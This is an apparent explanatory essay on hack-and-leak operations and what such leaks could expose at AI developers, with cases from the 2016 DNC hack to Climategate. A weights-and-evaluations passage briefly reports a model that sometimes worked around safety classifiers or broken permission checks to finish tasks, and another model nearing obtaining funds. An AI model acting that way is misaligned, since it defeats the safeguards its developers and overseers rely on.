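# Hack-and-leak threats to AI developers' internal documents and model weights

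## What a hack-and-leak operation is, and what AI developers hold

In March 2026 a group calling itself the Handala Hack Team broke into the personal Gmail account of Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, and posted photographs of him and a sample of more than 300 emails on its website. About a week earlier, the US Justice Department had seized two of the group's previous websites and announced that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security ran them, though Handala claims to be pro-Palestinian vigilantes.

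This was a hack-and-leak operation, in which someone breaks into a system to take private material, then publishes it to influence an audience. Handala was a front persona, meaning an invented activist, journalist or organisation that releases material to hide its real source. Researchers long studied the intrusion and the publication separately. James Shires (2019), in *Hack-and-Leak Operations*, observed that cybersecurity specialists looked at how intruders got in, while media scholars followed the leaked documents without asking where they came from. He proposed treating the whole operation as its own category.

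A hack-and-leak operation differs from other thefts in its purpose. Patel's emails dated from 2010 to 2019, and the FBI described them as "historical in nature". Reuters, whose report Malay Mail (2026) carried, could not authenticate them. A spy would probably have found little of use in that account. Gil Messing of the Israeli security company Check Point told Reuters that the aim was to embarrass American officials and "make them feel vulnerable". The hackers needed only to publish the emails to do that.

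### Espionage, extortion, whistleblowing and accident

In ordinary espionage, the thief breaks in the same way but keeps what he takes. In October 2026 the FBI described a variant in which hackers linked to Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, stole email in Southeast Asia and ran a portal that gave third parties access to it, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026). The public did not get access to the mail, and nobody was trying to sway public opinion. A company that discovers a quiet theft still cannot rule out publication, because the thief can change his mind at any time. In 2025 a group using the name "Robert" told Reuters that it was considering releasing 100 gigabytes of data, which it said it had taken from the White House chief of staff and others close to President Trump. Reuters never verified the claim,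 and the group stopped answering messages.

An extortionist steals data and threatens to publish it. Fortra's *What Is World Leaks?* describes World Leaks, a criminal operation that copies an organisation's files and demands money for not posting them on the dark web. Unlike traditional ransomware gangs, World Leaks no longer encrypts the victim's files. An extortionist wants to influence the victim rather than the public, and may publish nothing if the victim pays. If the victim refuses, its files can end up public, as in a hack-and-leak operation.

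Unlike hackers, whistleblowers are insiders with lawful access who disclose something they think is wrong, and they need not make it public. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for reports from employees of AI developers and exempts those reports from the state's public records act. An outsider often cannot tell a whistleblower from a hacker. Shires's later article, *The Simulation of Scandal*, notes that journalists or lawyers may present hacked material as an insider's leak to avoid legal trouble, and that an organisation with a disloyal employee may blame hackers, which helps with insurance claims and spares it scrutiny.

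Organizations sometimes expose their own files by accident, and others can then leak them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once left nearly 2,000 of its own source code files exposed for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. In 2010 the activist collective Anonymous attacked the website of ACS:Law, a British law firm that sent threatening letters to alleged pirates. The firm took the site down, then restored it with a settings mistake that exposed its email. Anonymous copied the email and posted it on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

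### The public interest hack

The ACS:Law story comes from the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's *The Public Interest Hack*, which deals with the border between hack-and-leak operations and activism, the hardest border to draw. Coleman defines a public interest hack as a "computer infiltration for the purpose of leaking documents that will have political consequence". She uses "public interest" to mean that the public takes an interest, not that it benefits. Her table lists nineteen cases between 2008 and 2017. One is the theft of emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware seller, by a hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) known as Phineas Fisher. Another is the 2016 release of the Democratic National Committee's emails by Guccifer 2.0, a persona that most of the security community traced to Russian intelligence.

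She distinguishes two classes. Hacktivists such as Phineas Fisher state their aims and set out to expose wrongdoing, while crews such as Guccifer 2.0 advertise the hack but hide the reason for it. She groups them together because they use the same method, which includes announcing that a hack took place. That requirement makes her category narrower than Shires's. It excludes a hacker who in the mid-1990s took documents from the Church of Scientology's servers and posted them to a mailing list without revealing how he or she had got them. It would also exclude a state that disguised an intrusion as an insider's leak, which Shires's definition would include.

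Activists and intelligence services pose much the same problem for a security team, or for an editor who has just received the files. The difference matters a great deal for moral judgement, and someone who thinks the Hacking Team release was justified has good reason to object to Coleman's grouping it with intelligence operations. But sorting releases by motive requires knowing the motive, and outsiders seldom do on the day of release. The Justice Department uses the word "faketivist" for the Iranian ministry's operations, and it described another of the ministry's fronts as a shell hacktivist entity.

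Even hackers can be unsure whether a leak is genuine. At the 2025 DEF CON conference, they read what they took to be a leak about North Korea in *Phrack*, a hacker magazine. *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (War on the Rocks, 2025) argued that it looked like a sloppy influence operation that targeted its readers and had undermined trust between hackers and Western intelligence agencies.

### Weights, safety evaluations and system cards

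An AI developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google holds the usual corporate files and some things that other companies do not have. The most valuable of these are the model weights. A language model turns a piece of text into numbers and combines them with billions of weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model runs, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Developers set the weights by training. The model predicts some text, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

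California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone who copies the finished weights gets the result of that training. With enough computing power, they can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes part of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to anyone and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users and relaxes some of those safeguards. Most of the blocking is done by classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes through the model and are not included in a file of its weights. During training, Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of the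 model with no safeguards.

Developers run safety evaluations to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. Anthropic concluded from its chemical and biological weapons tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also monitored the model inside the company and found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

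Those findings are public because Anthropic put them in a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and they can do so in a system card. Developers have therefore already published much of the bad news about their models, so a thief who wants a scandal has to find something they left out.

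### What a reader would learn from each kind of secret

Staff messages are the most likely material for a hack-and-leak operation. They show who objected to a release and how a manager replied, in words written for colleagues. Leaking them would mainly damage the developer's reputation, although an engineer's explanation of a method could also help a competitor. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder who got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023 reached discussions of the company's products and technologies but is believed not to have reached any algorithms or training data.

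AI developers hold unpublished evaluations, including the full text of reports published with redactions. Anthropic redacted some passages of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 because publishing them would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information for too little public benefit. A leak of the first kind of passage could give strangers a dangerous capability, while a leak of the second could give rivals a commercially valuable one.

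Drafts are the other form, and they mostly threaten reputation, because a reader can compare one with the final version and ask why a sentence was removed. The reason may be mundane. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected an outside group's findings to match that group's latest version. A stolen draft with the same errors could easily be mistaken for evidence of a cover-up.

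Employees and outside reviewers may have access to this material. SB 53 lets developers redact information for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic gave its technical employees access to the full sabotage report and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Giving more people access makes a developer's claims easier to check, but it also gives hackers more accounts to target.

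AI developers hold incident reports, some details of which they may never publish. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of chats at 133 million. Questions in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, about other incidents that year, suggest what a company may keep back: whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, what the models' reasoning traces showed, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. A leaked file with such details would hurt the company's reputation and possibly its legal position, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could also create a security problem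 by revealing which monitors had failed.

Source code shows how the developer trains, serves and monitors its models. Attackers would search it for flaws and competitors would search it for methods, so a leak would weaken the developer's security and give away its capabilities, though newspapers would find little in it to publish. Security details, such as who can reach the weights and what the monitoring covers, could help attackers plan another intrusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on model weight security, and its contents list shows another appendix only as redacted.

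Model weights are useful only when run, so their theft does harm by giving others the model's capabilities, and how much harm depends on the model. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thought in 2024 that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. Anthropic's own findings on Mythos 5.1 make that assessment hard to repeat. A developer may also hold weights for models more capable than any on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release.

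### Who would publish rather than keep

A thief who publishes a secret gives up the advantage of being the only one to have it, but an activist loses nothing this way, because they want the files only to show them to people. Phineas Fisher even offered $100,000 for hacks on banks and oil companies, according to a headline that *Big Fish, Little Fish, Critical Infrastructure* (2020) cites. What an activist would take from an AI developer is conjecture, but one who believed that the developer was hiding a danger would probably look for messages and incident reports, and one who believed that AI should belong to everybody might release weights.

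States can gain from publishing stolen material or from keeping it. Iran's intelligence ministry has published stolen documents to intimidate and take revenge. The Justice Department links the ministry's 2022 leak of Albanian government documents to Albania's support for an Iranian dissident group. A hostile government could use an AI developer's internal documents to discredit the company's assurances about safety. It would have more reason to keep stolen model weights than to publish them, at least if it had the computers to run them.

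Hired hackers have no stake beyond their fee, and whether they publish depends on the client. SC Media reported that Reuters found such firms advertising their work as litigation assistance and dumping stolen files on anonymous WordPress sites. According to Lawfare, the FBI has investigated a consultancy that worked for ExxonMobil over its alleged role in a hack-and-leak operation against environmental activists. *The Simulation of Scandal* examines the case of Farhad Azima, an aviation businessman whose emails appeared online during his legal dispute with the investment fund of Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. He accused the fund of being responsible, which it denied. Any AI developer in a lawsuit or regulatory fight has opponents who might benefit from its correspondence.

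Criminals want money, and they can usually get more for stolen data while it is still secret. *AISN 71* describes how hackers auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Extortionists publish stolen data chiefly to make the next victim believe their threats. Financial and political motives can also mix. DomainTools, a security company, tracked sellers of stolen data who by August 2026 were promoting military and government files as action against Iran's enemies. Others in the same circle acknowledged working with Handala.

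Rival developers have the least to gain from publishing what they steal. A rival that released stolen weights or training methods would also help all its other competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that all the major Western AI companies suspect Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means extracting capabilities from their models. Laboratories that do this have good reason to keep the results to themselves. Embarrassing messages would be the exception, since a rival cannot build anything with them.

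## How stolen material is released and amplified

Someone who publishes stolen files still has to get people to read them and care about them. A successful operation has about eight steps. The operators choose a target, steal its files, select what to release and invent a front persona. They then find an outlet, time the release and push for amplification, the spread of the material to a large audience through intermediaries, journalists and social media. Finally, the target replies, and a good reply can change what the story is about. Real operations combine or skip some of these steps.

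The 2016 operation against the US Democratic Party went through all eight, and prosecutors later reconstructed it almost day by day. The main source is the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment of twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tested the account because none of the officers has stood trial. The indictment includes the officers' web searches, private messages and bitcoin payments, which is far more than investigators usually make public.

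### Target, theft and selection

The GRU targeted more than 300 people connected with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, the Democratic National Committee, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. A presidential campaign suits a hack-and-leak operation because its opponents are eager to use whatever comes out. But if the candidate drops out of contention, the operators are left with files about someone who no longer matters to voters.

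The break-ins needed little technical skill at first. On 19 March 2016 the officers sent Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, an email disguised as a Google security alert, with a link to a page they controlled. Two days later they had more than 50,000 of his emails. On 6 April a DCCC employee clicked on a similar link and typed in her password. Within a week the officers were inside the DCCC's network, where they installed software that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. The software captured the password of a DCCC employee who could also log in to the DNC's network, and the officers used that password to get in on 18 April. At the end of May they took thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server.

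Defenders can stop a theft if they notice it in time. The DNC and DCCC both discovered the intrusions in May and hired a security company, which began shutting the intruders out in June. On 20 June the officers spent more than seven hours trying and failing to reconnect to their software on the DCCC's network, but by then they already had the most important emails. Evicting them could only prevent further copying, and it did not fully do that, because one version of the software stayed on the DNC's network until October.

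The officers selected material when they stole it, and later chose files to suit each recipient. They searched a DCCC computer for "hillary", "cruz" and "trump", and copied a folder on the investigations into the 2012 attack on American facilities in Benghazi, Libya. They later sent a candidate for Congress documents about an opponent, at the candidate's request. A reporter received papers on the Black Lives Matter movement and offered to write about their release. A state lobbyist who also published political news received 2.5 gigabytes, including personal details of more than 2,000 donors. Selection fails when the files are dull, or when the operators release so much that nobody finds the interesting parts.

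### Personas and outlets

The officers registered the website dcleaks.com on 19 April, seven weeks before they released anything, and launched it on 8 June as the work of "American hacktivists". They improvised their other persona, a supposedly lone Romanian called Guccifer 2.0, after the DNC announced on 14 June that Russian government hackers had broken in. The next afternoon, someone using a GRU server in Moscow searched for phrases that included "worldwide known" and "think twice about". About two hours later, both phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first blog post.

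A persona fails when investigators connect it to its makers, and Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks left plenty of connections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers*, the bitcoin operation that paid to register DCLeaks's domain also paid for the servers and domains behind the phishing emails. In late June, Guccifer 2.0 gave a reporter the password to a private part of the DCLeaks site, although Guccifer 2.0 posed as a Romanian with no connection to DCLeaks, which posed as a group of American hacktivists. But a persona only needs to last until its audience has made up its mind, and the charges came twenty months after the election.

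DCLeaks had a little over a million page views before it closed in March 2017, a small number in a country where more than 130 million people voted. The officers needed a larger audience, and WikiLeaks, which the indictment calls "Organization 1", offered one. On 22 June it invited Guccifer 2.0 to send new material, promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing". On 6 July it asked for anything on Clinton before the Democratic convention, because it expected her to win over supporters of her rival for the nomination, Bernie Sanders, afterwards. On 14 July, after some failed transfers, Guccifer 2.0 emailed WikiLeaks encrypted instructions for accessing the archive, and four days later WikiLeaks confirmed it had the files. WikiLeaks has said its source was not a state.

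Hackers who leak through news outlets need their cooperation, and an outlet can refuse. In 2024, several American newsrooms declined to publish files that Iranian hackers had taken from Donald Trump's campaign.

### The July and October releases

WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 DNC emails and other documents on 22 July, about three days before the convention. In some, committee staff derided Sanders, although the DNC had promised to stay neutral. The DNC chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation before the convention opened. The timing was effective because the emails concerned a dispute within the party, and both sides were about to meet at a televised convention.

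WikiLeaks instead released Podesta's emails, which the GRU had held since March, in about 33 instalments from 7 October to 7 November, the day before the vote. A large collection of emails is well suited to this approach. *The Simulation of Scandal*, Shires's study of four later operations in US politics, found that press coverage came in short spikes that faded within days, and that new documents set off new spikes. Publishing everything at once would probably have produced only one spike. But instalments also give the target time to prepare for the next release.

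The officers did some of the amplification themselves. They ran a DCLeaks Facebook page from the account of an invented American, "Alice Donovan", and a DCLeaks Twitter account from a computer they also used to promote a "flash mob" against Clinton. Reporters and political opponents were outside the officers' control but probably mattered more, because they already had audiences. Some approaches to such people failed. When Guccifer 2.0 asked someone in regular contact with senior members of Trump's campaign about a stolen Democratic turnout model, the person replied, "[p]retty standard."

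The DNC blamed Russia five weeks before WikiLeaks published its emails, but this did little good. The emails were genuine, and the committee ended up apologising to Sanders. On 7 October, the day Podesta's emails began to appear, the US government formally accused Russia of directing the thefts. The instalments continued for another month, and reporters kept searching them for stories. How much the leaks affected the election result is disputed, and their effect is very hard to isolate because the candidates were controversial and the country was polarised.

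### The Macron release of 2017

In spring 2017, someone tried a similar hack-and-leak operation against Emmanuel Macron, a centrist who faced the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen in the second round of the French presidential election. The most detailed account is *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* by Jeangène Vilmer (2019), who then headed the French defence ministry's institute for strategic research. The campaign said that phishing emails had begun arriving in December 2016. Hackers got into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues, and the latest email they took dates from 24 April 2017, less than two weeks before the final vote.

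By 3 May, Russian state media and American far-right activists had been spreading hostile rumours about Macron for months. The release began that day, two hours before the last televised debate, when a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted forged documents suggesting that Macron had a secret offshore bank account. Le Pen alluded to one during the debate. According to the BBC's *Macron Leaks*, the user appeared to be in Latvia but was probably faking the location. The same user then promised to post more material.

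On the evening of Friday 5 May, links to 15 gigabytes of files, including 21,075 emails, appeared on 4chan. Within 15 minutes two American right-wing activists, William Craddick and Jack Posobiec, had shared them on Twitter, and WikiLeaks followed at 9:31 p.m. French law required the candidates to stop campaigning at midnight and stay silent until the last polls closed on Sunday evening. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* describes how releasing everything at once took advantage of the press's inability to verify so much material quickly. One folder labelled as new material on Macron contained documents from 2002 unrelated to him, and forged messages in the dump hinted that he used cocaine.

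The campaign replied at 11:56 p.m., four minutes before the deadline. It said that hackers had stolen the files some weeks earlier, that the leakers had added fakes, and that the genuine documents showed only normal campaign business. The next day the national election commission asked the media not to report the contents, and most traditional media agreed to wait. *Le Monde* promised to publish any revelations after investigating them. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in almost half a million tweets within twenty-four hours. On Sunday Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote.

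Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital manager, later said that his team had created decoy accounts with false content and fed fake passwords and documents to the phishing pages, so that the hackers would waste time working out what was real. At least one leaked email looks like an in-house joke. It describes a plan to replace French military aircraft with Boeings, and copies in a CIA officer whose name comes from a French spy comedy.

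France took years to say who was behind the 2017 hack of Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. That June, the head of its cybersecurity agency said that practically anyone could have carried it out. American prosecutors charged GRU officers over the hack in 2020, and the French Foreign Ministry (*Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*, 2025) blamed the GRU for trying to destabilise the 2017 elections. Jeangène Vilmer had suspected both Russian intelligence and the American far right, which may have worked towards the same result without coordinating.

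### Why it had so little effect

Jeangène Vilmer calls the operation a failure because the election did not go the way the attackers wanted. This assumes that they wanted Le Pen to win and thought she could. One of Macron's associates interpreted the late release as Putin showing what he could have done. If the aim was to win the election for Le Pen, the simplest explanation for the failure is that Macron consistently polled 20 to 25 points ahead of her. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that Macron would probably have won even with a weaker response.

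The best-supported explanation for why the Macron campaign's leaked files caused so little trouble, even after the election when reporters were free to dig through them, is that they contained little of note. Macron's lead does not explain it. A journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that about 80 per cent were genuine, and nobody found anything illegal. French voters did respond to other disclosures. Earlier in the same campaign, revelations in the satirical newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* had ruined the chances of the former front-runner, François Fillon, whose wife was suspected of having drawn a large public salary for little or no work.

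The late release of the Macron files probably hurt the attackers too. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought the files had come out too late to affect the vote, and the German broadcaster DW called the release "late and lackluster". The campaign silence kept Macron from defending himself, but it also kept Le Pen from using the files and gave editors a respectable reason to wait. Given the size of Macron's lead, it is impossible to tell how many votes this changed.

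There is decent evidence that the amplification of the 2017 Macron campaign leak mostly reached people other than French voters. The data scientist Emilio Ferrara analysed 17 million tweets and found that the users who engaged with the leak were mostly foreigners with an existing interest in the American far right. The hashtag was in English. By Saturday morning most of the top tweets were in French, but the conversation had turned against the leakers.

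I would put much less weight on the decoys.

The accounts of the fake files come from Macron's campaign, which benefits from telling the story, and nobody has shown that the fakes slowed the hackers down. They may have helped the campaign disown real emails, since everybody knew that the files contained fakes. One of Macron's colleagues later said that the campaign had disowned a genuine message about laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May.

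Jeangène Vilmer also credits a French habit of rational scepticism but offers little evidence for it. A survey he cites supports the narrower claim that French people trusted traditional media more than social networks: 75 per cent trusted news from the former, and only 25 per cent trusted news they found on the latter. That difference would have made the newspapers' decision to wait matter more than it would elsewhere.

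### The British trade papers of 2019

A release that draws little attention at first can still spread widely later if someone with an audience finds it. On 21 October 2019 a Reddit user posted links to 451 pages of British government papers on preliminary trade talks with the United States. The user promoted them on other sites and on Twitter, but almost nobody noticed.

On 27 November, two weeks before a general election, Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, held up the papers at a press conference. He argued that they showed the government was putting the National Health Service up for sale, which the government denied. The papers had been on Reddit for five weeks, but reporters had ignored the anonymous account that posted them. Corbyn explained them in terms voters could understand, and reporters had to cover them because he led the opposition.

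On 6 December Reddit announced that it had linked the posts to an earlier Russian influence campaign and banned 61 accounts. Corbyn now faced questions about Russia as well as the health service, and Labour lost the election heavily. In July 2020 the British government said that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the election by amplifying the papers online. Reuters later reported that the hackers had taken them from the email account of Liam Fox, a former trade secretary. The case suggests that a leak's effect can't be judged by its first week, because stolen files that go unread at first remain available for someone to use later.

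### The Patel emails of 2026

Handala's release of Kash Patel's emails skipped several of the usual steps. The group published them on its own website rather than through an intermediary such as WikiLeaks. Its persona offered little cover because the Justice Department had just exposed it, and the emails came from an old personal account with little worth selecting. Outsiders could use email signatures to check some of the messages. The contents hardly mattered to news organisations, which covered the release because its victim ran the FBI.

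The FBI replied that the material was old, much as the Macron campaign had described its files as routine. That was a sensible answer to the charge that the emails revealed something. But Handala wanted to show that it could get into the director's account, and playing down the contents did not rebut that.

### Scandal, and the hack as the story

Shires proposed judging the impact of hack-and-leak operations by their technical characteristics, their social and political context, and their target audiences. He developed the framework from a case that cybersecurity researchers had largely overlooked, the release of Saudi foreign ministry documents by a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army. He suggested that the Russian actors behind the DNC operation might have used the Saudi leak as a rehearsal, but this is conjecture.

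The framework helps explain why the American and French operations turned out so differently. Both used phishing emails, bulk theft and promotion by WikiLeaks, but their context and audience differed. The American race was close and the French one was not, and the people spreading Macron's files mostly wrote in English for readers who could not vote in France. In the British case, only the audience changed between October and November, which was enough to change the outcome. But the framework does not assign weights to its parts, so it is better at explaining an outcome afterwards than at predicting one.

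*The Simulation of Scandal* describes hack-and-leak operations as deliberate attempts to direct public moral judgement against a target. The documents in such a "simulation" can be authentic. A scandal needs a gap between the standards people expect and what somebody did, and the operators try to make the public see one. The DNC emails fit this well, because staff remarks about Sanders conflicted with the committee's promise of neutrality. In the British case, Corbyn created the scandal, whatever the original poster intended. The Macron forgeries were an attempt to create a gap that the real emails did not show.

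The claim fits Patel's emails poorly. Nobody needed to think that he had done anything wrong for the release to embarrass him.

Shires also argues that hacking is risky for the hackers, because news coverage can focus on them and the hack instead of the leaked material. To test this, he collected the top Google search results for each of his four cases and sorted the articles by whether their headlines stressed the hack or the leaked material. Coverage of Yusuf Al-Otaiba, the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates in Washington, mostly dealt with the contents of his emails, while coverage of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, whose private messages reached a tabloid, mostly dealt with the hack. Coverage of the other two cases, those of the businessman Farhad Azima and the Republican lobbyist Elliott Broidy, was split about evenly.

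Shires thinks the target's reply partly explains the difference. Al-Otaiba mainly played down the emails. Bezos published his own account of the affair, accused the tabloid's owner of blackmail and hired investigators who blamed Saudi Arabia. Four cases that one researcher sorted by headline cannot establish this, and Shires acknowledges that his judgements are qualitative. There may also have been no hack behind the Bezos story, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported that his girlfriend's brother had supplied the messages. If so, a target can shift attention to a hack without being able to prove that one produced the leak.

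Macron's campaign is the clearest example of the reversal outside Shires's own cases. *The Macron Leaks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that journalists lost interest in the documents over the following days and concentrated on the attack. The campaign's statement helped shift their attention, as did researchers who traced the hashtag to American activists within hours. But the documents contained few revelations, so the case is little evidence of what happens when leaked material is damaging.

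Exposure of the 2016 hack did not protect the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The public had heard the accusation against Russia before WikiLeaks published the emails, but the DNC's chair still resigned over their contents. The hack became the bigger story only after the election, through years of investigations. In Britain, attention shifted to Russia's alleged role sooner, nine days after Corbyn's press conference on the leaked papers and six days before the vote. The papers were genuine, though, and the argument about the health service continued alongside the one about Russia.

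Handala's operation poses the opposite problem to the one Shires warned about. A group that wants to make officials feel vulnerable benefits from press coverage of the break-in, so a reply that draws attention to the hack helps it.

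## What past leaks did to scientists, companies and campaigners

The closest precedents for a leak of AI developers' files come from outside electoral politics. In 2009 someone published emails from a British climate research unit. In 2014 hackers published emails from Sony Pictures, a Hollywood studio, and from 2016 private emails between American climate campaigners appeared in newspapers and court filings. In each case people had written frankly to colleagues about something that outsiders were fighting over.

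### The East Anglia emails

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia compiles one of the main records of global temperature. Someone copied more than 160 megabytes of files from one of its servers, including nearly 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents, according to Sauter's *The Illicit Aura of Information*. On 17 November 2009 the thief tried to post the archive on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. The scientists noticed and warned the university that day. Two days later, links to the archive appeared on climate sceptics' blogs.

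Governments were due to meet in Copenhagen on 7 December to negotiate a climate treaty. The timing suggests that the thief wanted to influence the summit, but nobody has confirmed this. The police closed their investigation in 2012 without naming a suspect. Observers have suspected Russian state actors, oil interests and sceptics (Uren, 2024, *How Hack and Leak Shapes Public Policy*).

In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" in a graph to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring data, which researchers use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. One set of this data matches measured temperatures until about 1960, then falls while thermometers show warming. Jones had left out the later tree-ring data and continued the line with thermometer readings, and by "trick" he meant a neat method. Sceptics wrongly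 took him to mean that temperatures were falling and that scientists had covered it up.

That explanation takes much longer to give than the accusation. The blog Watts Up With That named the affair "Climategate", and within a week James Delingpole, a columnist for the *Telegraph*, had asked whether it was the "final nail in the coffin" of man-made global warming. Most mainstream reporters covered the story later, and they reported the theft and the accusation together. Sauter argues that readers of a stolen archive assume its owners hid it because it was incriminating. They then distrust experts who try to explain it, because anyone who understands the jargon seems to be on the owners' side.

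British and American inquiries, including those by a House of Commons committee and the US Environmental Protection Agency, found no evidence that the scientists had manipulated their data. Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant who led a review for the university, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt. But he called Jones's graph misleading because readers were not told about the join, and he criticised the unit's resistance to requests for information. Jones had also asked a colleague to delete emails. The archive therefore exposed a failure of openness, which sceptics presented as proof of fraud.

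The first British inquiry reported on 31 March 2010, more than three months after the Copenhagen summit ended. The summit produced no binding treaty, but governments already disagreed about who should cut emissions and who should pay, and nobody has shown that the emails changed any country's position. The harm to individuals is much clearer. Jones stepped down temporarily, received death threats and later said he had considered suicide. US Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

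### What the surveys measured

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, make the main case that the emails changed public opinion. They surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around the New Year of 2010. The share who believed that global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83 to 74 per cent.

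Between the two surveys, unemployment rose from 6.6 to 10 per cent, a new president took office, the news media paid less attention to the climate, and December 2009 was unusually cold. Gallup had already recorded falling concern in spring 2009, months before the release of the emails. The drop between the surveys therefore cannot by itself show what effect the emails had.

The researchers also asked people about the emails directly, and only 29 per cent had heard of them. Among the 236 people who had followed the story at least a little, 53 per cent said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, equivalent to 12 to 13 per cent of all adults. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who had never trusted climate scientists might give the same answer. Among those who had followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives reported a loss of trust, against 9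 per cent of liberals. The emails may have mostly given existing sceptics another reason for their views.

Jon Krosnick, a Stanford political scientist, concluded that the emails had no meaningful effect. In his survey of 1,055 adults, 70 per cent trusted scientists at least moderately, compared with 68 per cent a year earlier (Shwartz, 2010, *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real*). However, his interviewers called people between 17 and 29 November 2009, when few Americans could have heard of the emails, so his result is closer to a measure of opinion before the scandal than after it.

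Leiserowitz and colleagues note that another poll, taken two weeks apart from Krosnick's, asked the same question and found trust in what scientists say about the environment 11 per cent lower. That is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, although different polling organisations can get different answers to the same question. If trust did fall, it soon recovered. *Large majority of Americans still believe in global warming, Stanford poll finds* (2010) reports that 71 per cent of the 1,000 adults Krosnick surveyed in June 2010 trusted scientists at least moderately.

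In the same poll, 9 per cent both knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, close to the 12 to 13 per cent that Leiserowitz and colleagues found. The two teams mainly disagree about whether one in ten Americans is a lot. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the affair, but 71 per cent of those could not recall any details.

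Web searches also show that attention was brief. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found short bursts of searching after the release, but no lasting rise in a search term they treated as a sign of scepticism. Carbon Brief objected that someone who searches for an alleged hoax may be looking for the rebuttal.

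National averages can also miss the smaller audiences that keep a story going. Maibach (2011) reported that the affair undermined belief in global warming among American television weather forecasters, who explain the weather to millions of people. A study described in DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) found that sceptical bloggers were still writing about the emails five years later, with growing interest.

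### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, Sony Pictures employees found a threatening message on their screens from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The hackers had copied a huge amount of data and then wiped many of the company's computers. Over the next few weeks they published unreleased films, salaries, tens of thousands of Social Security numbers and the mailboxes of senior executives.

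Reporters were most interested in the private remarks in Sony's emails. Amy Pascal, who ran the film studio, and the producer Scott Rudin had joked about which films with Black actors President Obama might like. Both apologised, and Pascal lost her job within three months. Other files showed that Jennifer Lawrence had earned less than her male co-stars in *American Hustle*, which she later wrote about in an essay on unequal pay. The emails hurt Sony even though they had little to do with the hackers' quarrel with the company.

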